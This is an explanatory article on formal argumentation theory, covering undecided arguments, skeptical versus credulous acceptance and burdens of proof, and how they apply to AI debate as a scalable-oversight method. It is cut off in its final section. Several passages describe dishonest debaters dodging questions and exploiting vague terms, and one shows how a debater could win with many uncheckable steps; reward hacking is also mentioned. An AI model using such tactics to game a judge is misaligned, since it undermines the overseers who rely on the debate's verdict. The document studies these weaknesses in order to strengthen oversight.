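# Undecided claims in argumentation and AI debate: burden of proof, tie-breaking and reward

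## What is an undecided argument, and how does one arise in an AI debate?

Formal argumentation is the study, within logic and artificial intelligence, of how to draw conclusions from arguments that conflict. The method is to list the arguments in a dispute, note which ones attack which, and work out which can be accepted. Arguments that are neither accepted nor rejected are called undecided. AI debate is a proposed way to train and supervise AI systems on questions that people cannot easily answer for themselves. Two AI systems argue in front of a judge, who picks a winner, and the result becomes the training reward. A debate can also end with a claim that one side has failed to establish and the other has failed to refute, so whoever runs the training needs a rule for such claims. Courts use the burden of proof, which settles in advance who loses when doubt remains.

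### Arguments, attacks and three labels

The standard formalism goes back to a 1995 paper by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. An argumentation framework is a set of arguments and a record of which argument attacks which. It can be drawn with a dot for each argument and an arrow for each attack. It leaves out everything else about the arguments, including their wording, who made them and how plausible they sound. In *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin attribute the formalism's wide use to this simplicity, but call it an oversimplification to treat the theory as a self-sufficient account of argument.

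Evaluating a framework means giving every argument exactly one label. An argument is *in* if it is accepted, *out* if it is rejected, and *undecided* if one withholds an opinion on it. Suppose a witness places the defendant at the scene (argument c). The defence replies that the witness was abroad that day (b, which attacks c), and the prosecution answers that the passport stamp dates from another year (a, which attacks b). Nothing attacks a, so a is *in*. That makes b *out*, and c is *in* because its only attacker is *out*.

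A complete labelling is one that follows this pattern everywhere:

- an argument is *in* exactly when all its attackers are *out* (an argument with no attackers passes automatically);
- an argument is *out* exactly when at least one attacker is *in*.

In the remaining case, an argument is labelled undecided because at least one of its attackers is undecided and none is *in*. *Compiling Arguments in an Argumentation Framework into Three-valued Logical Expressions* (2019) states this as a separate rule, so abstaining needs a justification, just as accepting and rejecting do. Labelling all three arguments about the witness undecided would break the rule, since there is no ground for doubting a.

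The same rules can be written as arithmetic. If *in* is 1, *out* is 0 and undecided is ½, then an argument's value is 1 minus the highest value among its attackers, or 1 if it has none. The ½ is just a label for undecided, not a probability.

Many frameworks have more than one complete labelling, and two kinds matter most here. The grounded labelling is the complete labelling with the fewest arguments *in*, and every framework has exactly one. Baroni and colleagues explain how to build it step by step. One first labels *in* every argument without attackers, and *out* everything those arguments attack. One then labels *in* any remaining argument whose attackers are all *out*, labels its targets *out*, and repeats this step until nothing changes. Any argument still unlabelled is undecided. A preferred labelling is a complete labelling whose set of *in* arguments cannot be enlarged, and a framework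 may have several.

The smallest case where the two come apart has two arguments, a and b, that attack each other. One witness reports that the traffic light was green and another that it was red. The step-by-step procedure never gets started, because each argument has an attacker, and so the grounded labelling leaves both undecided. Accepting a and rejecting b also satisfies the rules, however, and so does the reverse. *Measuring Inconsistency in Argument Graphs* (2017) lists the same three complete labellings for its two-argument example:

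| Labelling | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| grounded | undecided | undecided |
| preferred | *in* | *out* |
| preferred | *out* | *in* |

Two arguments that attack each other cannot both be *in*. They also cannot both be *out*, because rejecting an argument requires an accepted attacker. The two preferred labellings each accept one argument and reject the other, so we must still choose whether being *in* under just one labelling is enough for acceptance.

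Three arguments in a ring (a attacks b, b attacks c, c attacks a) don't allow even that choice. Applying the arithmetic around the ring gives a = 1 − a, which only ½ satisfies, so the one complete labelling leaves all three undecided. The result depends on the length of the ring. According to *Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2014), a framework without rings of odd length has preferred labellings that leave nothing undecided, and a framework without rings of even length has only one preferred labelling. Two witnesses who contradict each other form a ring of length two, which is why either one can be accepted and the other rejected.

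### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the game on which later work on AI debate is based. Two debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge then reads the exchange and decides who won. Training rewards each debater for winning, and the game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's equally. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater trained hard enough to win will tell the truth, even on matters the judge could not have worked out alone.

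Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. This exchange is one path through a much larger tree, which contains every possible objection to either answer, every reply to each objection, and so on. No judge could read the whole tree. The hope is that two strong debaters will pick the path that matters, much as one game between strong Go players is good evidence about which opening move was better. Irving and colleagues also ran a small trial using images of handwritten digits, with an image classifier as the judge. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two programs argued over the digit and chose the pixels,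 the true answer won on 88.9% of the images.

Free-form debates between people went less well. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that in experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, the dishonest debater could often dodge questions and steer attention away from the weak part of the case. They moved to stricter rules, under which each debater backs a claim with a few sub-claims and the opponent lists objections. The debater either concedes an objection, which then becomes part of the argument, or challenges it. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round, and the process repeats until nothing is left to challenge or the debate reaches its depth limit. The judge then rules on one narrow point, and that ruling decides the whole debate. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes described this as one debater holding a tree in their head while the other walks down it looking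 for a flawed leaf, which is a statement at the end of a branch.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts debate among the primary approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work their supervisors cannot fully check. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training language models on debate, with a weaker model as judge. It lists as a limitation that tasks with value judgments or ambiguous correctness may behave differently from the ones in its experiments. Many claims in those tasks would probably end up undecided.

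Neither the 2018 game nor the later OpenAI rules let the judge declare a draw. A debater may argue that nobody can answer the question, but then wins or loses on that position. Argumentation theory has three labels, including "undecided", but the judge has only two verdicts, so an undecided argument still has to result in a win for one side.

### Burdens and standards of proof

Courts face the same mismatch, and lawyers use three concepts to deal with it. The burden of production is the duty to bring enough evidence for a claim to be considered at all. *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (Calegari and Sartor, 2020) sets the threshold at evidence that would establish the claim if nobody argued against it. The burden of persuasion is the duty to establish the claim to the required standard, or lose on it if doubt remains at the end. The standard of proof is how far the case for the claim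 must outweigh the case against it. EBSCO's *Burden of proof* gives the range as running from a preponderance of the evidence in civil cases to proof beyond a reasonable doubt in criminal ones.

The two burdens can fall on different people. In a murder trial, on Calegari and Sartor's account, the defendant must bring some evidence of self-defence, but once she has, the prosecution must persuade the court that she did not act in self-defence. FindLaw's *Burden Of Proof* notes that people use the phrase "burden of proof" for either burden and sometimes for the standard of proof as well. Prakken and Sartor note that legal systems differ in how openly they draw these distinctions.

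A claim that fails the burden of production never enters the framework, so it gets no label. The burden of persuasion applies to claims that are in the framework and are labelled undecided. Descriptions of AI debate sometimes include a burden of persuasion without naming it. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), the judge rules on whether the transcript proves the proposed answer. Read literally, this means that any remaining doubt counts against the answer, whereas a judge who only picks the better of two debaters is not told to treat doubt this way.

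### Where the doubt comes from

A debate tree, however large, produces no undecided claims on its own. Every objection in a tree attacks only the statement above it, so no chain of attacks returns to its starting point. In any finite framework like this, arguments can be labelled from the leaves up. A leaf has no attackers, so it is *in*. Every other argument is labelled after all its attackers, and its value is 1 minus the maximum of theirs, which is again zero or one. *Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* states the general result that a framework without cycles has a single preferred labelling, which is also the grounded one and leaves nothing undecided. Undecided claims therefore arise in a debate only when claims attack each other or when the judge cannot settle a leaf.

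Mutual attack is common when the parties defend rival answers. "Alaska" and "Bali" exclude each other before anyone has given a reason. *Rashomon Memory* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) presents a system in which several language-model agents interpret the same business event from different points of view. A client-relations agent reads an old 15% discount as an investment in trust, a finance agent reads it as lost margin, and a risk agent reads it as a precedent that could bind the firm later. Each agent may attack the others' readings, and the program computes the grounded labelling of the resulting argument graph. If all the readings attack each other, none is accepted, and the system shows the user all of them and the attacks between them.

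That system computes its labels exactly, but they are only as reliable as the attacks it is given, and language models decide which attacks exist. Sadowski and Chudziak name the reliability of the resulting graph as their central open problem. An agent that objects to everything will generate mutual attacks, and therefore undecided labels, where a less combative critic would have found no conflict.

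A system can also forbid mutual attacks by design. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) does this in a fact-checking method that treats each retrieved document or passage as an argument. A model scores each item's credibility, and when two items contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the less credible one. Because attacks run only from higher to lower credibility, they cannot form a cycle, and no argument is left undecided. When the method used the grounded labelling to filter the evidence, it beat a model answering directly from the same evidence on all three fact-checking datasets, though on one of them it did even better without the filter. This comparison does not isolate the effect of forbidding cycles. The design also has drawbacks, because even the smallest gap in credibility settles a contradiction completely, and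 an exact tie produces no attack, so two items that contradict each other can both be accepted.

The plain theory does not allow for unsettled leaves, because it counts every leaf without attackers as *in*. In a debate, however, the judge rules on the leaf and may be unable to decide. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin flip that nobody ever reveals, about which no debate can be useful. They also imagine a dispute over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, where the debaters must keep narrowing the disagreement to one inference simple enough for the judge to check. If the debate reaches its length limit before then, the judge still cannot check the last statement.

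There are two ways to record this. The first is to give the leaf a label from outside and apply the rules to everything else. *On the Existence of Characterization Logics and Fundamental Properties of Argumentation Semantics* (2020) summarises a precedent from 2014, in which Pietro Baroni and others treat a framework as a box that receives labels from its surroundings and passes labels on. The second is to add the leaf's denial as a further argument and let the two attack each other, like the witnesses at the traffic light. Both methods leave the leaf undecided under the grounded labelling, but they differ under preferred labellings. The added denial produces one labelling where the leaf is *in* and another where it is *out*, while a leaf labelled undecided from outside stays undecided in all of them.

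### A worked tree

Let the claim r be that a bridge is safe to reopen. The challenger raises two objections: an inspection found a crack in the north pier (x), and the steel came from a faulty batch (y). The claimant answers x with leaf p, that the crack is in the cladding and does not reach the pier, and y with leaf q, that the delivery papers show a different batch.

Suppose the judge looks at a photograph and accepts p, but the delivery papers are illegible, so q stays undecided. Objection x is *out* because it has an accepted attacker. Objection y is undecided because its only attacker is undecided. The claim r is undecided as well. It cannot be *in*, because y is not *out*, and it cannot be *out*, because neither x nor y is *in*. No objection to the bridge has succeeded, but the claim is still not accepted, and it is open to dispute whether a doubtful objection like y should be able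 to prevent a claim from being accepted.

Now suppose the photograph shows the crack running into the pier, and the judge rejects p. Then x has no remaining attacker, so x is *in* and r is *out*. The steel no longer matters, because r stays *out* whether y is accepted, rejected or undecided.

| Leaf p | Leaf q | Objection x | Objection y | Claim r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *in* | *in* | *out* | *out* | *in* |
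| *in* | undecided | *out* | undecided | undecided |
| undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| *out* | any label | *in* | any label | *out* |

Because x and y play the same role, the table still holds if the two leaves are swapped. Numerically, the value of r is the lower of the values of p and q. The claimant needs both answers to hold, so the claim fails if either is rejected.

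When a debate follows only one branch, its result can depend on who chooses the branch. If the challenger chooses, she will pick the branch that leads to the weaker of the two leaves. That leaf has the same label as r, so the short debate gives the same result as the whole tree. If the claimant chooses, the results can differ. With p rejected and q undecided, he would rather debate q, the claim about the steel, and the debate then leaves r undecided even though the full tree refutes it. Barnes and colleagues had no settled rule for picking the objection and, to be conservative, let the dishonest debater pick. That makes sense for a stress test, but an undecided result may then partly reflect who picked the objection.

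### Three things it is easy to confuse with "undecided"

An undecided claim need not be 50% likely, although the claim that a fair coin under a cup shows heads is both. Suppose r needs both p and q to be true, and these are undecided leaves, each with an independent 50% chance of being true. Then r has a 25% chance of being true. If r needed ten such leaves, its chance would be below one in a thousand. The rules label r undecided in both cases because they don't multiply probabilities. A judge may also think a claim 80% likely and still leave it undecided because the standard of proof is higher than that.

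By contrast, a method that scores claims and applies a cut-off always returns an answer. Han and colleagues' second method for debates gives the main claim a strength between 0 and 1, adjusts it for the arguments on either side, and answers "true" if the result is at least 0.5. In its neutral setting the claim starts at exactly 0.5, so if the arguments for and against cancel out, the strength stays at 0.5 and the claim comes out true. In a tie, the method therefore places the burden of proof on whoever denies the claim.

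An undecided argument differs from one that nobody has examined yet. *A Labelling Framework for Probabilistic Argumentation* (2017) has a fourth label, OFF, for arguments left out of the part of the graph under evaluation. In the tree above, if p is *in* and nobody brings up the steel, the only objection to r is x, which fails, so r is *in*. If somebody brings up the steel and the judge cannot settle it, r is undecided. In practice, most of a debate tree goes unexamined, which tends to help the claimant. Barnes argued on AXRP that if the opponent has looked for a flaw and the leaf they end on is sound, one can be confident about the whole tree. This inference supports branches that a capable opponent chose to skip, but not a branch that the opponent took and that ended in doubt.

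Some questions have no definite answer because they have no definite meaning. Barnes and colleagues found that several of their promising physics questions were underspecified, with a reasonable case for a second answer, and they hoped to fix such questions by rewording the set-up. They also saw dishonest debaters exploit vague terms by claiming to have meant whatever suited the point under attack. Sadowski and Chudziak asked their agents whether a contract renewal had been a success and got four incompatible answers, depending on whether success meant trust, margin, legal exposure or holding off a competitor. If those four answers attack each other, the grounded labelling marks them all undecided, as it does the claims of the two witnesses at the traffic light. The labels therefore don't distinguish a dispute that camera footage would settle from one that no further evidence will settle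 until somebody says what would count as success.

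## Does choosing skeptical or credulous acceptance assign the burden of proof?

The two witnesses at the traffic light give us two preferred labellings, one where the light was green and one where it was red, so we need a further rule to get a single answer. A semantics, such as "grounded" or "preferred", is a criterion for picking out labellings. Skeptical acceptance requires a claim to be *in* under every labelling that the chosen semantics allows, while credulous acceptance requires it to be *in* under at least one. "The light was green" fails the skeptical test and passes the credulous one. *An introduction to argumentation semantics* (Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, 2011) treats deciding which claims to accept as a separate, non-trivial step after finding the labellings.

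Choosing skeptical or credulous acceptance does not always determine who bears the burden of proof, because who loses also depends on whose claim is tested and on how the judge's doubt enters the framework. Suppose the claimant says the light was green, the challenger says it was red, and neither can show that the other is wrong. In this case, the claimant loses under skeptical acceptance, which puts the burden on him, and wins under credulous acceptance, which puts it on the challenger.

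### Testing a claim or testing its rival

Let b be the only attacker of a, and suppose that no labelling leaves anything undecided. The two tests are then linked as follows:

1. Under any complete labelling, a is *in* exactly when b is *out*, because b is its only attacker.
2. Since nothing is undecided, b is *out* exactly when b is not *in*.
3. So under each labelling, exactly one of a and b is *in*.
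4. Hence a is *in* under every labelling exactly when b is *in* under none.

So argument a passes the skeptical test exactly when b fails the credulous test and, by the same reasoning, passes the credulous test exactly when b fails the skeptical one. Caminada's *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion* gives a version for any number of attackers under stable labellings, which are complete labellings that leave nothing undecided. An argument is *in* under every stable labelling exactly when none of its attackers is *in* under any stable labelling.

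Both preferred labellings of the traffic light are stable, so the result applies there:

| Claim tested | Test | Result | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was green" | skeptical | fails | the side that says red |
| "It was red" | credulous | passes | the side that says red |
| "It was green" | credulous | passes | the side that says green |
| "It was red" | skeptical | fails | the side that says green |

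A skeptical test of "green" always gives the same winner as a credulous test of "red". Choosing skeptical acceptance therefore assigns the burden of proof only once someone specifies which claim is being tested. Whoever writes the question can keep the same rule and still move the burden to the other side, by asking whether the light was red instead of whether it was green.

Legal models make this choice explicitly. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Argumentation and Standards of Proof*, model an English case of 1844 in which a fisherman named Young had almost closed his net around some fish when a rival, Hitchens, sped into the gap and caught them. As the plaintiff, Young had to prove his case. The model places this burden on him by starting with the argument that the court should find for Hitchens, which Young has to bring arguments to defeat.

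An AI debate on a yes-or-no claim has an obvious claimant, but a debate between rival answers, such as Alaska and Bali, does not. If the two answers attack each other and neither debater makes progress, both answers fail the skeptical test and pass the credulous one, so the judge can't use either test to choose between them. Someone must first decide which answer needs proving, and that decision will also affect how hard each debater tries to settle the question.

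The link between the two tests depends on the assumption that nothing is undecided. One direction holds without that assumption. If a is *in* under every labelling, its attackers are *out* under every labelling, so none of them can pass the credulous test. The converse can fail, because an argument may fail the skeptical test even though none of its attackers passes the credulous one. Doutre and Mengin point this out in *On sceptical vs credulous acceptance for abstract argument systems*, where they discuss refuting skeptical acceptance by proving that an attacker is *in* under at least one preferred labelling. This method can miss such arguments, but it is complete for frameworks without cycles of odd length.

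The ring of three arguments, which always stays undecided, shows the problem. No argument in it passes the skeptical test, even though no attacker passes the credulous test. The choice between the two tests therefore makes no difference here, and whichever side's claim is tested loses.

### The same rules as standards of proof

Atkinson and Bench-Capon relate the acceptance rules to standards of proof instead of burdens. Their example has five arguments. C and D attack each other, both of them attack B, B attacks A, and E stands apart from all the attacks. They give these arguments no content, but a burglary trial fits the pattern:

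- A: the defendant had nothing to do with the burglary.
- B: a neighbour saw him at the house that night.
- C: a hotel clerk says he was in Leeds that night.
- D: his cousin says he was in York that night.
- E: a window at the house was broken.

The two alibis exclude each other, but either one would refute the neighbour. There are two preferred labellings, depending on which alibi we accept:

| Argument | Grounded | Preferred, accepting C | Preferred, accepting D | Suggested standard |
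|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | *in* | *in* | *in* | beyond doubt |
| A | undecided | *in* | *in* | beyond reasonable doubt |
| C | undecided | *in* | *out* | scintilla of evidence |
| D | undecided | *out* | *in* | scintilla of evidence |
| B | undecided | *out* | *out* | none |

Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest that an argument is established beyond doubt if it is accepted in the grounded labelling, and beyond reasonable doubt if it is accepted in all preferred labellings. They suggest that an argument accepted in only some preferred labellings has a scintilla of evidence, meaning that there is at least something to be said for it. They call B indefensible.

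The three tests are nested. An argument that is *in* under the grounded labelling is *in* under every preferred labelling, and an argument that is *in* under every preferred labelling is *in* under at least one. The paper gives this chain in reverse, so that credulous acceptance implies skeptical acceptance. It also describes the grounded extension (the set of arguments that the grounded labelling accepts) as a preferred extension. The example contradicts both statements. C passes the credulous test but fails the skeptical one, and the grounded extension, which contains only E, is not preferred because one can add A and C to it. Every preferred extension does, however, contain the grounded one. These errors do not affect the suggested standards.

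The status of A is more of a problem. A is supposed to hold beyond reasonable doubt, but its only defence is two alibis that cannot both be true, each with no more than a scintilla of evidence behind it. The rule for A requires only that B fail whichever alibi we accept. A court might conclude instead that one alibi witness was wrong and that the other could be wrong too.

The table also has no row for the balance of probabilities, the ordinary civil standard. Atkinson and Bench-Capon attribute this to the formalism, which records attacks between arguments but not their strength, so nothing in it favours the clerk over the cousin. They consider adding probabilities. If C has probability 0.7 and D has 0.3, the labelling that accepts C is more probable, and A still has probability 1 because both labellings accept it. If D has only 0.2, A falls to 0.9. The remaining 0.1 covers possibilities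 that nobody has argued for, such as the defendant having been in neither city. They think the grounded labelling is probably safer in that situation. They also doubt that such numbers are normally available.

A less demanding repair is to rank the witnesses by credibility, so that an attack from a less credible source fails. If the clerk outranks the cousin, C defeats D and only one preferred labelling remains. Atkinson and Bench-Capon find a single ranking too crude, because one witness may have had a better view of one event and a worse view of another. They propose instead that the parties argue about each conflict separately. The resulting version of the facts is then justified, arguable or unsupported, and the standard of proof determines which of these is good enough.

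They illustrate this with the fishing case, adding an invented dispute over whether Young's nets were breaking. A professional fisherman presumably keeps his nets in order, and Hitchens had a reason to say otherwise. That makes Young's version arguable, which they think is enough for a civil case but perhaps not for a criminal one. The information that separates the two standards here comes from outside the original attack graph.

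### Six degrees of acceptance

Both tests reduce a set of labellings to yes or no. Wu and Caminada (2010), in *A Labelling-Based Justification Status of Arguments*, keep more of the information. They define the justification status of an argument as the set of labels it gets across all complete labellings. Three labels have eight subsets, but two of these cannot occur. The empty set is impossible because every framework has a complete labelling. The set containing just *in* and *out* is impossible because the grounded labelling accepts or rejects an argument only if all complete labellings do so. If one labelling accepts the argument and another rejects it, the grounded labelling must leave it undecided. Six statuses remain:

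| Labels it can get | Name | Example | Grounded test | Skeptical test (preferred) | Credulous test (preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *in* | strong accept | E | passes | passes | passes |
| *in*, undecided | weak accept | A | fails | may pass | passes |
| *in*, *out*, undecided | undetermined borderline | C and D | fails | fails | passes |
| undecided | determined borderline | a ring of three | fails | fails | fails |
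| *out*, undecided | weak reject | B | fails | fails | fails |
| *out* | strong reject | an argument that E attacks | fails | fails | fails |

The entry is "may pass" because weak acceptance guarantees only that no labelling rejects the argument. Some preferred labelling might still leave it undecided.

The grounded labelling leaves an argument undecided in four of these six cases, and credulous acceptance helps the claimant in only two of those four. In the other two, determined borderline and weak reject, he loses under every test because there is no consistent position in which his claim is *in*. So credulous acceptance does not resolve all doubt in the claimant's favour.

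Wu and Caminada also disagree with Atkinson and Bench-Capon about what "beyond reasonable doubt" requires. In their example, one witness says the suspect stabbed the victim and another says he shot the victim. The accounts are incompatible, but in both the suspect killed the victim. The conclusion "he killed the victim" takes the label of the best argument for it, so it is *in* under both preferred labellings and undecided under the grounded one. That makes it a weak accept, like A in the burglary. Atkinson and Bench-Capon would treat an argument that is *in* under every preferred labelling as proved beyond reasonable doubt. Wu and Caminada think the standard requires acceptance under every complete labelling, including the grounded one, so they would not convict.

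They pair this with a harmless example that has the same attacks. A man was born in Holland, which suggests that he is Dutch, and has a Norwegian name, which suggests that he is Norwegian. Either way he probably likes ice skating, and they find that conclusion reasonable enough for planning a trip to the rink. Since the two frameworks are identical, the attack graph gives no basis for acting on one conclusion but not the other. Wu and Caminada leave that decision to the user: "we report, you decide". A designer of AI debates is in the same position as that user and has to choose a standard based on how harmful a wrong verdict would be.

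### What each player has to do

The acceptance tests can also be played as a game between a proponent and an opponent, here the claimant and the challenger. Modgil and Caminada's *Proof Theories and Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* sets out such games for grounded and credulous preferred acceptance. The claimant opens with the argument under test. The players then take turns, each attacking the other's last move, and a player wins a line of play by making a move the other cannot answer. The loser of a line can go back and try a different reply. An argument passes the test if the claimant, using arguments that do not attack each other, can win whatever the challenger plays.

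In both games, the challenger may bring every available attack, and the claimant must answer each with at least one counterattack. The games differ mainly in who may repeat an argument. In the grounded game, the claimant may not reuse an argument within a line of play, while in the credulous preferred game this ban applies to the challenger.

In the traffic light example, the winner depends on which player is barred from repeating an argument. The claimant opens with "green", the challenger attacks with "red", and the claimant's only available reply is "green" again. The grounded game forbids that repetition, so he loses. The credulous game allows it but bars the challenger from repeating "red", her only possible reply, so he wins.

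The burglary takes a little longer:

1. The claimant opens with A, that the defendant was not involved.
2. The challenger attacks it with B, the neighbour's sighting.
3. The claimant attacks B with C, the Leeds alibi.
4. The challenger attacks C with D, the York alibi.
5. The claimant can attack D only with C.

In the credulous game, the claimant plays C a second time and wins, because the challenger may not repeat D. In the grounded game, the claimant may not repeat C and so loses the line. Playing D at the third step instead would not help, because the challenger would answer with C.

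Modgil and Caminada say that the grounded semantics places "the highest burden of proof" on an argument because the argument may not take part in its own defence. The claimant has to appeal to a different argument, then to another if the challenger attacks that one, and so on until he reaches an argument she cannot attack. Caminada and Podlaszewski's *Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue* describes an equivalent game in which the claimant has to persuade a maximally sceptical opponent.

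The claimant has less to prove in the credulous game. In *Preferred Semantics as Socratic Discussion*, Caminada compares it to the way Socrates questions people in Plato's dialogues. The claimant says he has a reasonable position in which his claim is accepted. The challenger picks an argument that attacks something he has accepted, points out that he must therefore reject that argument, and asks on what grounds. She wins if he has no answer or if she leads him into a contradiction. She may not repeat a question he has already answered, but he may repeat an answer, because one answer can deal with several questions.

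The neighbour's sighting, B, fails even this test. Anyone who accepts B must reject the Leeds alibi, and the only ground for rejecting it is the York alibi. But the York alibi also attacks B, so they would have to both accept and reject the York alibi.

The thesis looks weaker in the games than it did in the traffic light example. If credulous acceptance put the burden of proof on the challenger, we would expect her to have to establish something. But in the Socratic game, which tests credulous acceptance, she only asks questions, and the claimant loses if he leaves even one unanswered. The games differ in how good his answers must be. In the Socratic game they only have to be consistent with each other, while in the grounded game they must ultimately rest on arguments that nobody can attack.

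These games also differ from an AI debate in how much one win proves. Caminada notes that in his version of the credulous game, the claimant can prove that the argument passes by winning a single completed discussion. This works because the challenger may return to any earlier move, so the discussion ends only when she has no questions left. The burglary takes five moves, and the challenger needs to raise just B and D. A debate that follows one branch of a tree stops much earlier, with most objections untried, so a win is weaker evidence whichever acceptance rule the designers intended.

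### Two ways to write "the judge cannot tell"

When the judge can settle every leaf in a debate tree, the choice between the tests makes no difference, because there is only one complete labelling and a claim passes either all the tests or none. Their results can differ only when the judge cannot settle a leaf, and they then depend on how we represent that doubt in the framework.

Let l be a leaf that the judge cannot settle. In one encoding, l and its denial attack each other, as in the traffic light example, so l is credulously but not skeptically accepted.

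Another encoding adds an argument s that attacks both itself and l. Wu and Caminada explain that s has to be undecided. If s were *in*, all its attackers would have to be *out*, including s itself. If s were *out*, it would need an attacker that is *in*, but its only attacker is s. They compare this to the liar paradox, "This sentence is false." Since s is undecided under every complete labelling and is l's only attacker, l is also undecided under every complete labelling and can never pass the credulous test. Adding s therefore has the same effect as assigning the leaf an undecided label from outside.

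The bridge example from the worked tree shows how this affects a verdict. The claim r, that the bridge is safe to reopen, depended on leaf q, that the delivery papers show a different batch of steel, but the papers were illegible.

| How the doubt about q enters | Grounded label of r | Skeptical test of r | Credulous test of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| q and its denial attack each other | undecided | fails | passes |
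| a self-attacking argument attacks q | undecided | fails | fails |

With mutual attack, accepting q defeats the objection about the steel and makes r *in*, while rejecting q allows the objection to succeed and makes r *out*. With the self-attacking argument, q, the objection and r are undecided under every labelling. The claimant therefore wins with mutual attack and loses with the self-attacking argument, although the debate, the judge's doubt and the credulous rule are the same in both rows.

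Neither encoding is right for all cases. Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that mutual attack often arises naturally when we lack the information to know whether some fact holds. Mutual attack suits a coin under a cup, which must show heads or tails. It also seems to suit the delivery papers, which either show a different batch or do not. But the claimant cited those papers as his evidence, and because they are illegible, they give the judge no reason to think the batch was different. Someone who takes this view would prefer the self-attacking argument, under which q is not accepted in any labelling. The choice of encoding here decides whom the missing evidence counts against, which is what a burden of proof is supposed to settle. A designer who chooses an encoding for technical convenience therefore assigns the burden without meaning to.

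Combining mutual attack with credulous acceptance makes a claim very easy to accept, even when it needs many leaves. Suppose r needs ten answers to hold, the judge can settle none of them, and each has its own denial. The framework has 2^10 = 1,024 preferred labellings, and r is *in* under only one of them, where all ten answers are accepted. r still passes the credulous test, however unlikely it is that all ten are true. A debater could exploit this by building a case from many steps that nobody can check.

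### What an acceptance rule leaves out

An acceptance rule combines two things that lawyers treat separately, the burden and the standard of proof. Modgil and Caminada describe grounded acceptance as a high burden, while Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe it as a high standard. The skeptical preferred test is easier for the claimant than the grounded test, and the credulous test is easier still, but he always has to pass the test. By the link derived above, if nothing is undecided and the challenger's rival claim is the only attacker, she wins under the credulous test only if her claim is accepted under every labelling. The verdicts are the same whether we describe this as a very low standard for the claimant or a very high one for the challenger. None of these rules places the burden on the challenger and lets her discharge it on the balance of probabilities.

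Credulous acceptance can also approve both a claim and its denial, as it does with the two colours of the traffic light and the two alibis. This does little harm if the test only determines which claims deserve a hearing, and a scintilla of evidence looks closer to the burden of production than to a final verdict. But approving both sides is awkward when the judge has to name a winner.

Courts occasionally give something to both sides, though not because of doubt alone. Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe a 2002 Californian case about a valuable baseball hit into the crowd for a record-breaking home run. One fan, Popov, had the ball partly in his glove when a mob knocked him down, and another, Hayashi, picked it up. The judge found that nobody would ever know whether Popov would have kept hold of it. He also held that the assault had denied Popov a fair chance to complete the catch, which gave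 Popov a legal interest in the ball, and that Hayashi had done nothing wrong. He therefore ordered the ball sold and the proceeds divided.

Another limit is that one acceptance rule covers every claim in the framework, whereas legal burdens differ from claim to claim. Zeno, an earlier system that Atkinson and Bench-Capon review, lets each issue have its own standard of proof. If an objection must meet the preponderance of the evidence and falls short, the main claim can still hold beyond reasonable doubt. The burden can also differ between claims in ordinary conversation. In Caminada's example, a speaker predicts a tax cut. The critic replies that a cut would cause a budget deficit, which would lead to a European Union fine, which would rule out the cut. The speaker answers that the Union has stopped issuing such fines because of a financial crisis. The critic must then defend her claim that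 a deficit leads to a fine, even though the speaker made the original prediction. The games for abstract frameworks do not include this shift, because they take the attacks as given.

The tests also differ in how much computation they need. For preferred labellings, Doutre and Mengin report that credulous acceptance is NP-complete and skeptical acceptance is Π₂ᵖ-complete, and computer scientists generally believe the second class is harder. The burglary example shows why. The claimant can show that A passes the credulous test by presenting one set of arguments that defends itself, such as A together with the Leeds alibi, which anyone can check quickly. To show that A passes the skeptical test, he also has to deal with every rival position.

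Doutre and Mengin turn this into a game in which each move is a set of arguments. The claimant presents A and the Leeds alibi. The challenger presents the York alibi, which conflicts with that set. The claimant replies by adding A to the York alibi, which shows that the challenger's position also supports the claim. Caminada leaves such games out of his survey because they have no link with natural discussion. That would also make them hard for a human judge to follow.

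The strictest test, which uses the grounded labelling, takes the least computation. The step-by-step procedure for finding that labelling settles at least one new argument in each round or stops, so it never needs many more rounds than there are arguments. With a dozen arguments, a computer can run any of the tests immediately. Computing time becomes a concern only for large graphs with many mutual attacks.

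## How can a burden of proof be written into the evaluation of arguments?

A single acceptance rule cannot reflect legal burdens of proof, which differ between claims and can move when the same claim comes up in another court. Prakken and Sartor, in *Formalising arguments about the burden of persuasion* (2007), describe an Italian dispute in which the burden moved between two trials. A law of 1909 made archaeological items found in Italy the property of the State, unless they were found before it came into force. Mr L. possessed some such items and said that an ancestor of his had found them before 1909. Nobody could establish when they were found. The criminal court held that the prosecution had to show that the items belonged to the State, and it acquitted Mr L. of archaeological theft. The State then sued for the items and won, because the civil courts held that Mr L. had to prove that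 they were found before 1909.

To reproduce both rulings, a formal model must record who bears the burden of proof on which claim. Researchers have tried recording this in the standard that each statement must meet, in the rule that determines which attacks succeed, and in a second round of labelling after the first. The three approaches often agree on who wins, but they can label doubtful intermediate points quite differently.

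### A standard for each statement

*The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) describes Carneades, a formal model and computer program in which each statement can have its own standard of proof. An argument counts for or against a statement, and it applies if its premises hold and no exception to it does. An audience, such as a judge, gives each argument a weight between 0 and 1. A statement is acceptable if the arguments that apply to it meet its standard.

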